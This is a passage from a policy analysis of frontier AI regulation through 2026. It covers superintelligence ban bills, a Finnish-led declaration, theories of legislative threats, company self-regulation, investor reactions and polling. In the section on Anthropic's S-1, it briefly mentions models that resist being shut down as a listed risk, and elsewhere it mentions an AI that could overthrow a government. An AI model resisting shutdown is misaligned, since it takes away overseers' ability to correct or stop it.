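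California Insider quotes ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, as saying that legislators can restrict precursors "while leaving untouched many benign specialised AI applications". The draft partly supports him, since ministers would have to publish their reasons for each precaution and keep the burden proportionate to the risk. A system that predicts the shapes of proteins would probably face few restrictions. But Miotti's reply does not help developers of general-purpose models, because the draft would also have ministers cover harmless abilities that are likely to improve dangerous ones, and programming is an obvious candidate.

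In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for ControlAI itself, Leahy and Alfour argue that countries should ban superintelligence unilaterally but not its precursors, which have many military, scientific and economic uses. They describe an American ban on new data centres as "unilateral disarmament". Sobel's bill does not ban data centres, but it would outlaw automated AI research in Britain whatever other countries did. None of the leading companies trains its models in Britain, so the country has less to lose from such a ban, but the ban would also achieve less.

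### Enforcement and foreign developers

The draft law would cover a project if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work took place in Britain, so a company that did all its work in Texas would commit no offence. Google DeepMind, which is based in London and uses AI to improve Gemini, would be the most exposed of the large developers. But its parent company could move the research to California, and Britain would then lose the jobs without making superintelligence much less likely.

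The American bill would cover far more of the industry, but not China's part of it. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), a hostile article on a conservative site, asks who would enforce a ban "anywhere in the world" when the Senate's authority ends at the US border.

The sponsors propose a treaty. Sobel's bill would require ministers to seek one and hold at least one ministerial meeting on the subject every six months. Leahy and Alfour want an agreement that takes effect only once enough countries have joined, so that no country has to stop first. Countries would inspect one another and punish violations with export controls, sanctions and trade embargoes. Their essay also mentions a "right to self-defense" against countries that pursue superintelligence, which could mean military action.

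Such a treaty would also have to define superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes it as "AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". That definition would exclude an AI that could overthrow a government but wrote novels poorly, whereas Sobel's would include it.

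No such treaty could work without the United States. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He was evidently using the word to mean AI in general, not in ControlAI's sense, because he went on to say that American documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which he thought sounded fake. But he also said he would not "stifle growth", so supporters of a ban can take little comfort from the difference in meaning.

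### The bills as a way to move governments

When Sanders unveiled the bill, he said, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," according to Wu's *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026). Casar wanted a ban to be a top priority for Democrats if they won Congress. After they did, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause, regulation and a permanent ban. In Britain, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, planned to call for a global treaty to pause superintelligent AI and for an international safety agency in his September conference speech, according to Nation.Cymru.

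It is hard to say how much of this the bills caused, because the Hugging Face break-in and public warnings from AI companies' own staff were pushing politicians in the same direction. The two bills are not independent evidence of a trend, because ControlAI wrote the British one and, according to *TIME* as quoted by RedState, "consulted on the U.S. one". RedState's article also includes a claim that the American bill "was drafted in London", which is more than *TIME*'s words support.

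### The Finnish-led declaration

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their declaration on 21 September. The one-page *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) makes three requests. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should "explore" creating an institution that could set standards, help verify that countries follow them, and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of ability.

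The declaration uses the word "mandatory" in its request to companies, but no government promises to pass a law. A government could therefore sign the text and keep relying on voluntary agreements, although most readers would take the word to mean that the signatories favour a legal duty to test. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the declaration is not binding and does not specify which levels of AI ability would lead states to meet.

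The organisers deliberately did not ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Stubb hoped that the United States and China would eventually join. He personally preferred a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but left the body's form open so as not to put off governments wary of the UN.

Leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries signed at the launch, along with the president of the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. France, Italy, Poland, Britain, the United States and China were not among the signatories.

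Trump's UN speech adequately explains the American absence. Burnham's government gave no public reason for Britain's absence. But he was about to meet Trump for the first time, and said he wanted to "assure" him that Britain would look for a "sweet spot" between doom-mongering and no further guardrails. This and Darren Jones's remark about AISI's access to American models suggest that Britain stayed out mainly to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

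China's reasons are less clear. Xi Jinping had already spoken of AI that would "always remain under human control", according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026), and the declaration contains much the same idea. But a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had condemned "fearmongering" and "confrontation" in response to Amodei's September essay. China may have objected to a text that Western governments had largely shaped, or to letting outsiders verify what its developers were doing.

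Eight of the original 20 countries belong to the EU, so the AI Act already requires developers selling there to evaluate their most powerful models. None of the other 12 appears to have introduced a frontier AI bill since signing. The clearest later step by a signatory is another pledge. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November Finland joined other governments and several AI companies in promising to test powerful models for dangerous abilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

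Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, criticizes the signatories in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He argues that a treaty would take years, while the EU and the United States could already use existing law to punish companies and their executives. This is a fair criticism of the European Commission, which signed the declaration seven weeks after gaining the power to fine developers and had fined none by early December.

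Most signatories risked little by signing the declaration, because they have no leading developer that might leave or lobby against them. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that they would accept the drawbacks of a law. Canada's and Australia's signatures are somewhat stronger evidence, because both countries depend heavily on the United States and risked annoying it. Britain's refusal is more informative than most of the signatures, because its government had something to lose by signing and chose to protect it.

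The signatories could still influence foreign developers by making independent tests a condition of sale, though the declaration does not propose this. The list of signatories also gives a rough count of the countries that might support Burnham's Manchester Compact at the G20. Only five of the G20's 19 member countries signed at the launch: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye.

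## How the signals changed what companies, investors and the public expected

By December 2026 governments had been signalling frontier AI laws for about three years. Some of the signals were accurate and others were badly misleading:

| Signal | Speaker | How specific it was | What abandoning it cost | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Binding regulation", June 2024 | Labour's manifesto | A "handful" of companies; no duties or date | Criticism in Parliament | No bill |
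| Veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | Gavin Newsom, governor of California | Pointed to a later law but not its contents | Some embarrassment | He signed SB 53 a year later |
| A bill to make testing agreements binding, November 2024 | Peter Kyle, UK technology secretary | Two measures; unclear timetable | Very little, because companies kept cooperating | Ministers planned a broader bill, then stopped promising one |
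| No pause in the AI Act, July 2025 | Thomas Regnier, European Commission spokesman | Fixed starting dates | Parliament and the Council had to agree to any change | Frontier duties began on time, but high-risk rules did not |
| Memorandum on the RAISE Act, December 2025 | Kathy Hochul, governor of New York | Amendments she had settled with legislators | A broken deal | She signed the amendments in March 2026 |
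| Order on voluntary model reviews, June 2026 | Donald Trump | Up to 30 days of review; no compulsory licensing | Nothing in law | Export controls on two Anthropic models within about two weeks |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, US House | 74 pages of legal text | A public split between its authors | No vote; Trahan began rewriting it |
| Regulation if voluntary arrangements failed, August 2026 | Kanishka Narayan, UK AI minister | No deadline or trigger | Very little | AISI lost some access in September; no bill |
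| Call for mandatory testing, September 2026 | Leaders of Finland, Norway and other countries | Three requests; no promise of a law | Very little | No sign of new bills outside the EU |

A signal's reliability depended more on whether the speaker could drop the plan alone, as British ministers could and the European Commission could not, than on how detailed the signal was. Trump's order was one of the most precise signals, but it was not reliable. Newsom is a partial exception, because nobody could have forced him to sign a second bill, although he faced a legislature that had passed the first one by large majorities.

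### How a threat can work without a law

A conditional threat to legislate can succeed without a law being passed. *Legislative Threats* (Halfteck, 2006) uses game theory and ten case studies to argue that American legislators often regulate this way. For the threat to work, companies must believe that a law will follow if they refuse and that it won't if they comply. If they expect the law either way, they gain nothing by complying early.

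Halfteck argues that a threat can be credible if the legislator has committed to it beforehand, has a reputation for carrying out threats, or is angry enough to act even if it hurts them politically. Narayan's threat in August was weak on all three counts. He had committed to nothing, and his party had already dropped one AI bill. The effects of threats against a whole industry are harder to predict, Halfteck adds, because each company may leave the others to make the concessions.

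He doesn't recommend making such threats. They let legislators avoid votes, vetoes and judicial review, and he argues that in the long run they discourage private investment and do more harm than good. He would prefer a statute that targets risks or outcomes, takes effect after a delay and expires unless it is still needed. The EU's rules for frontier models have a delayed start but no expiry date.

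*Agency Threats* (Wu, 2011) defends threats by regulators, at least in industries that are changing quickly. A regulator that waits gives up its influence just when an industry is taking shape. If it writes a rule too early, though, it may turn a bad guess into law, which is harder to revise than a threat.

Wu's critic Jerry Brito thinks this is a false choice, because regulators can investigate first and decide later (Brito 2014, *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*). The two disagree about a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, who chaired the US communications regulator, told internet providers to let customers use whatever applications they liked. His agency then investigated a small telephone company for allegedly blocking internet calls, and the company settled for $15,000. Wu sees the speech as a threat that worked, while Brito sees it as an order with no legal basis and notes that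 courts later held that the agency lacked the authority to make such rules.

Frontier AI closely fits Wu's description of an uncertain industry. But AISI cannot open an investigation, as Powell's agency could, so Narayan's threat depended on companies believing that Parliament would act. The White House was in a stronger position when it told developers in December 2026 to hire outside auditors, because officials had already used export controls against one developer and could do so again.

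Companies can also act before anyone threatens them. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models this as a game in three stages. Companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether a stricter law is worth the effort of organising and lobbying. The companies then make and sell their products under the resulting rules. If companies cut pollution enough in the first stage, they can satisfy consumers enough that lobbying no longer seems worthwhile.

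This strategy works only when organising is neither very expensive nor very cheap for consumers. If it is very expensive, companies have little reason to fear a law, so they do nothing. If it is very cheap, consumers will lobby unless companies make huge concessions, so companies may stop trying to prevent a law. Under certain conditions, consumers who accept the voluntary cuts end up better off than if they had lobbied for a law, because they avoid the cost of lobbying.

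Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on 17 toxic chemicals that US law did not restrict at the time. Emissions fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. States where more people belonged to conservation groups had lower emissions, even after correcting for the possibility that pollution made people join. Maxwell and colleagues also suspect that a 1987 federal rule requiring companies to disclose their emissions increased the threat of regulation in most states. If disclosure has the same effect in AI, a light law like SB 53 could make a stricter one more likely, which would give companies a reason to behave better in the meantime.

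### When it pays to prepare

Some invented figures show how a company might respond to a signal. Suppose that preparing now for a possible law costs 10, that adapting in a hurry after it passes costs 40, and that preparation is useless if no law passes. If *p* is the company's estimate of the chance of a law, waiting has an expected cost of 40*p*. The company should prepare if

40*p* > 10, or *p* > 25%.

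The threshold depends on the ratio of the two costs. If legislators gave everyone two years to comply and adapting later cost only 20, the company would wait to adapt until it thought a law was more likely than not.

A vague promise gives a company less reason to prepare, even if the company believes it. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the preparation will match what the law requires. This halves the expected saving from 40*p* to 20*p*, so preparing is worthwhile only if 20*p* > 10, and the threshold for *p* rises from 25% to 50%. Labour's manifesto specified no duty, so even a developer that believed it had nothing definite to do.

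A broken promise lowers *p* itself. Suppose a company thinks a government is equally likely to be serious or not serious about passing a law. A serious government has a 60% chance of passing one in any year, and a government that isn't serious has a 5% chance. The company therefore estimates a 32.5% chance of a law in the coming year, and prepares. If the year passes without one, the company has reason to doubt that the government is serious, and its estimate for the next year falls to about 21%. It should now wait. After a second year without a law, the estimate falls to about 13%, and a new minister who makes the same promise will find it hard to get the company's attention.

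Voluntary action can lower *p* too. Suppose a law has a 40% chance of passing if companies do nothing, but only a 10% chance if they take a step that costs each of them 4. A company that takes the step pays 4 and faces an expected later cost of 4, for a total of 8, which is less than the 10 it would pay to prepare for the law. The industry then behaves better and prepares less for a law. But each company would prefer its rivals to pay for the step, because all of them benefit from the lower chance of a law.

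### What companies did before they had to

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government weakened its promise of an AI law, saying only that it would "seek to establish" legislation. Nathan Benaich of Air Street Capital, which invests in AI companies, said AI labs would be "collectively breathing a sigh of relief" that the government was not rushing, according to Fast Company. His remark suggests that the manifesto had raised expectations of a law, since people feel relief only about something they thought might happen. But he was an investor guessing what developers felt. He correctly treated the wording as a delay, even though the government still said it would legislate.

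Kyle's short bill gave companies almost no reason to prepare, however likely they thought it was to pass, because its testing duty would only have made existing agreements binding. In the example's terms, a developer that already submitted its models for testing would have paid almost nothing to adapt later.

Companies' safety frameworks influenced legislation at least as much as they resulted from anticipatory compliance, meaning changes that companies make because they expect a law. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December, before Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 and years before any law required them. Legislators later wrote the practice into SB 53 and measures modeled on it. Requests from governments probably helped to spread the practice, since many companies published frameworks only after promising to do so at the Seoul summit.

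Companies responded more clearly to rules that already had a legal basis and a date. Most of the leading American developers signed the EU's Code of Practice about a year before the Commission could fine anyone. In the Lords debate of June 2026 (recorded in Hansard), Lord Black of Brentwood gave a British example from outside AI safety. After Britain's competition regulator imposed binding requirements on Google's search business, Google had just announced that it would give publishers worldwide more control over how it used their work. Lord Black has an interest in the outcome as deputy chairman of the Telegraph's publisher, but the case suggests that a binding British rule can change an American company's conduct.

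Within weeks of Narayan's threat in August, AISI lost access to some new models, and ministers did not respond with a bill. Companies could reasonably conclude that the threat was weak, although this was not an entirely fair test, because much of the pressure to withhold models came from the White House.

Voluntary cooperation made a British law less likely. In July Narayan used AISI's success in getting models without a statute as an argument against passing one, much as Maxwell and colleagues would predict. Experiments support this. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) described voluntary environmental programmes to voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in an industry took part. The experiments did not involve AI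 testing, but they may explain why the leading AI developers benefit politically from agreements that cover all of them.

Self-regulation can also backfire. Lyon and Maxwell (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, argue that a company that improves voluntarily shows regulators how much it can manage. If a law passes anyway, officials may demand more from that company than from others. Something similar may have happened with outside evaluators. Anthropic gave METR's staff close access to its systems by mid-October 2026, and by early December the White House was telling all frontier developers to hire auditors. Anthropic wanted audits, but a company that opposed them would have been wiser not to prove that they were practical.

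Lobbying is another sign of what companies expect, because fighting a bill that has no chance of passing wastes money. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 once it had a text and a timetable for votes. In August 2025, two months after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Its backers evidently thought state laws were a real possibility. The fund also shows that a strong signal can provoke resistance as well as compliance.

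### What investors feared

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. It had to describe the company's risks to investors, and those risks fill 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", models that resist being shut down, and lawsuits over harm the models cause.

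Anthropic also warned investors that its public positions on safety and regulation might lead officials to investigate it, enforce rules against it selectively, treat it badly in government purchasing or make visa decisions that hurt its staff, as Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports, citing Politico. Another political risk in the filing is organised opposition to data centres, which could limit the company's computing power.

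An S-1 is weak evidence of what a company expects. Lawyers list every risk they can think of, partly to protect the company from shareholder lawsuits, and they rarely say how likely each one is. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later the company announced that it had delayed its next models anyway.

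Investors had already seen how quickly officials could act when the administration restricted Anthropic's models in June. The cloud computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) at the time that companies like Anthropic obviously carried regulatory risk. He expected the two sides to make up within 48 hours and quarrel again about six weeks later, but the controls lasted about two weeks. He also warned that intervening case by case has a "chilling effect" on research, because developers cannot tell which release will cause the next dispute.

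The largest market reaction came on Thursday 5 November, two days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. The Nasdaq fell 5.5% and the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, their worst one-day falls since April 2025, according to Mollman (2026), in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*. The Nasdaq rose 1.09% on Friday, recovering about a fifth of what it had lost.

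KJZZ's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) attributes the fall to worries that Democrats would restrict the industry. Investors may have feared limits on data centres more than a frontier AI law, since the companies that suffered most were those that build, supply or rent out data centres. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that AMD fell 15% during the day, CoreWeave 12% and Nvidia 9%, while Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google DeepMind is a frontier developer, fell only about 2%. A frontier AI law would impose duties on Google but not on CoreWeave. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated at the time that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity due to open in the US in 2028.

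Trading the day before supports this reading. CNA's *AI, data-center stocks slump as Democratic sweep clouds expansion plans* reports that shares in the largest cloud companies held up on Wednesday because some investors thought slower construction would stop those companies from overspending. The prospect of safety audits would be unlikely to prompt that reaction. KJZZ instead reports that shares rose across the board that day, in relief that control of Congress was settled. If KJZZ is right, the election result does not easily explain Thursday's fall, because investors had already known it for a day.

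Investors had other worries too. US interest rates had risen in late summer, smaller data-centre companies were finding it harder to borrow, and doubts were growing about whether AI would earn back its enormous costs. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record high.

Economists use an event study to separate the effect of an announcement from everything else. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, and treat the remainder as the effect of the news. In its simplest form,

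abnormal return = actual return − (β × market return),

where β measures how strongly the share usually responds to the market. Suppose β is 1.5 for Nvidia and 1 for Alphabet. With the market down 4.4%, Nvidia should have fallen 6.6% and Alphabet 4.4%. Nvidia's abnormal return was then about −2.4%, and Alphabet's was about +2.4%. On these assumed figures, the news was bad for the chipmaker and relatively good for the developer.

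This is only a rough illustration. AI companies make up so much of the market that subtracting the market's fall also removes part of the effect, and Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising. Any study of earlier signals, such as the veto of SB 1047, would also have to rely on large companies for which a frontier AI law was a minor concern, because Anthropic had no public share price until November 2026. The sell-off is good evidence that investors feared limits on data centres, but it provides little evidence of how they would respond to a law on model safety.

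### Whether uncertainty deterred investment in Britain

Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman, said in the Commons debate of December 2025 that the government's failure to be clear about its plans undermined business confidence, with a "chilling knock-on effect on investment and innovation" (Hansard), but he gave no figures.

This is plausible in theory, because a company that cannot easily reverse an investment may do better to wait until it knows the rules, even if it expects to like them. For example, a company cannot move a data centre abroad in response to an unwelcome bill. Halfteck's warning about the long-run harm from threats relies on similar reasoning.

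But Labour's original promise concerned only a handful of developers, and none of the leading ones trained its models in Britain. The June 2025 plan for a comprehensive bill created more uncertainty, particularly about copyright. Spencer's claim is more plausible for companies that wanted to train models on British books and journalism.

The investment figures show no obvious sign that Labour's promise of an AI law deterred investors. Stanford University's AI Index puts private investment in British AI companies at about $3.8 billion in 2023 and $4.5 billion in 2024, the year Labour made the promise. In September 2025, while the government still planned a comprehensive bill, American technology companies announced about £31 billion of British investment during Trump's state visit, including £22 billion from Microsoft. However, companies may not spend all they announce, and private AI investment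 grew by about 20% in Britain in 2024, compared with about 60% in the United States.

Spencer could fairly reply that British investment would have grown faster if ministers had been clear, and the totals can't rule that out. But the United States differs from Britain in many ways besides its rules, and Spencer mentioned expensive energy and a shortage of available investment as other obstacles in the same speech. A better test would compare companies that the bill would have covered with similar ones that it would not, before and after each change of plan. Without such a comparison, his claim is a reasonable hypothesis with little evidence.

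Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat, argued in the same debate that a lack of rules was the problem. She said businesses were telling her they could not spend money on technology they did not trust. She was talking about customers and Spencer about developers, so both could be right, but neither had measured the effect.

### Broad support, and a vote about data centres

The British public wanted AI laws before ministers dropped theirs. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, and 87% said they would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems were safe before release. ControlAI campaigns for strict laws, and respondents did not have to weigh any downsides of the one it proposed. But a larger survey for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, conducted over the winter of 2024–25, also found support for AI laws, with 72% saying that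 laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier.

The Ada Lovelace Institute later found that 89% of the public supported an independent AI regulator. In June 2026 Lord Holmes quoted the institute's view that government policy was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". The figure is strong evidence that the public opposes leaving AI companies to regulate themselves, but weaker evidence that it wants a frontier AI law, because people may want a regulator mainly to deal with unfair hiring software, chatbots or fraud.

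American opinion was similar. In a spring 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant AI developed more slowly.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), a survey of registered voters published on 29 September, found that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. "Guardrails" could mean anything from age checks to a ban on superintelligence. In the same poll, 42% trusted Democrats more on AI and 29% trusted Republicans more. Another 16% had no opinion on which party to trust on AI, compared with 4% to 6% for each of the other six issues, which included health care and immigration.

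*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, describes the results of NBC's November exit poll as answers about data centres alone. In the poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their congressional vote and another 33% called them a "major" factor, while 76% said they would oppose a new one in their own community. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, and suggest that voters gave lawmakers a mandate to act on AI. But voters could have called data centres "crucial" or "major" because of their electricity bills, so the poll may not show that AI was a decisive issue.

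CBS interviewed thousands of voters for its own exit poll, at polling places and in the weeks before the election. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of these voters too, but not the most important issue. Most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and those voters tended to oppose a local data centre. Attitudes to data centres and to AI are therefore connected, but CBS did not ask voters to choose between kinds of AI law.

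A survey of 1,000 American adults in August gives a better idea of their reasons, because respondents explained their views in their own words. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, written by the researchers who ran the survey, reports that 65% opposed a data centre in their community. Answers mentioned concern for the environment in 28% of cases, quality of life in 15% and utility bills in 10%. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. Democrats who treat the election as a vote for frontier AI legislation are therefore claiming more than the evidence supports.

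Politicians mostly followed public opinion on data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development" but announced a halt to new data-centre permits as opposition grew. He still lost the election to a Democrat who called the halt a pause in name only. Trump kept supporting data centres, but 52% of Republicans in the August survey opposed having one nearby.

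Mollman cites a Newsweek analysis in which members of Congress who supported data centres were more likely to lose their seats. This doesn't show that they lost because of that support, since Republicans were much more supportive of data centres than Democrats, and many Republicans lost in a Democratic landslide that had several causes. The August survey is better evidence. It found a link between opposing data centres and planning to vote Democratic even after allowing for party and ideology, though this doesn't prove that one caused the other.

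British ministers' statements probably had even less effect on public opinion. Few voters can have noticed when Kyle's bill changed or disappeared, and support for regulation stayed high after ministers stopped promising a law.

Most of this support existed before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, so the incidents of 2026 could not have created it. They may have made people care more about the issue. To measure that, pollsters would have had to ask the same question shortly before and after the Hugging Face break-in, but the questions about "guardrails", "rules" and an "independent regulator" are too different to compare. The break-in probably did not turn Americans against data centres, because most opponents in the August survey, taken within weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, gave local or environmental reasons.

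The incidents seem to have influenced politicians and companies more directly. In August, OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53 and British ministers started talking about legislation again. Public support for regulation had already been high for at least a year and a half by then.
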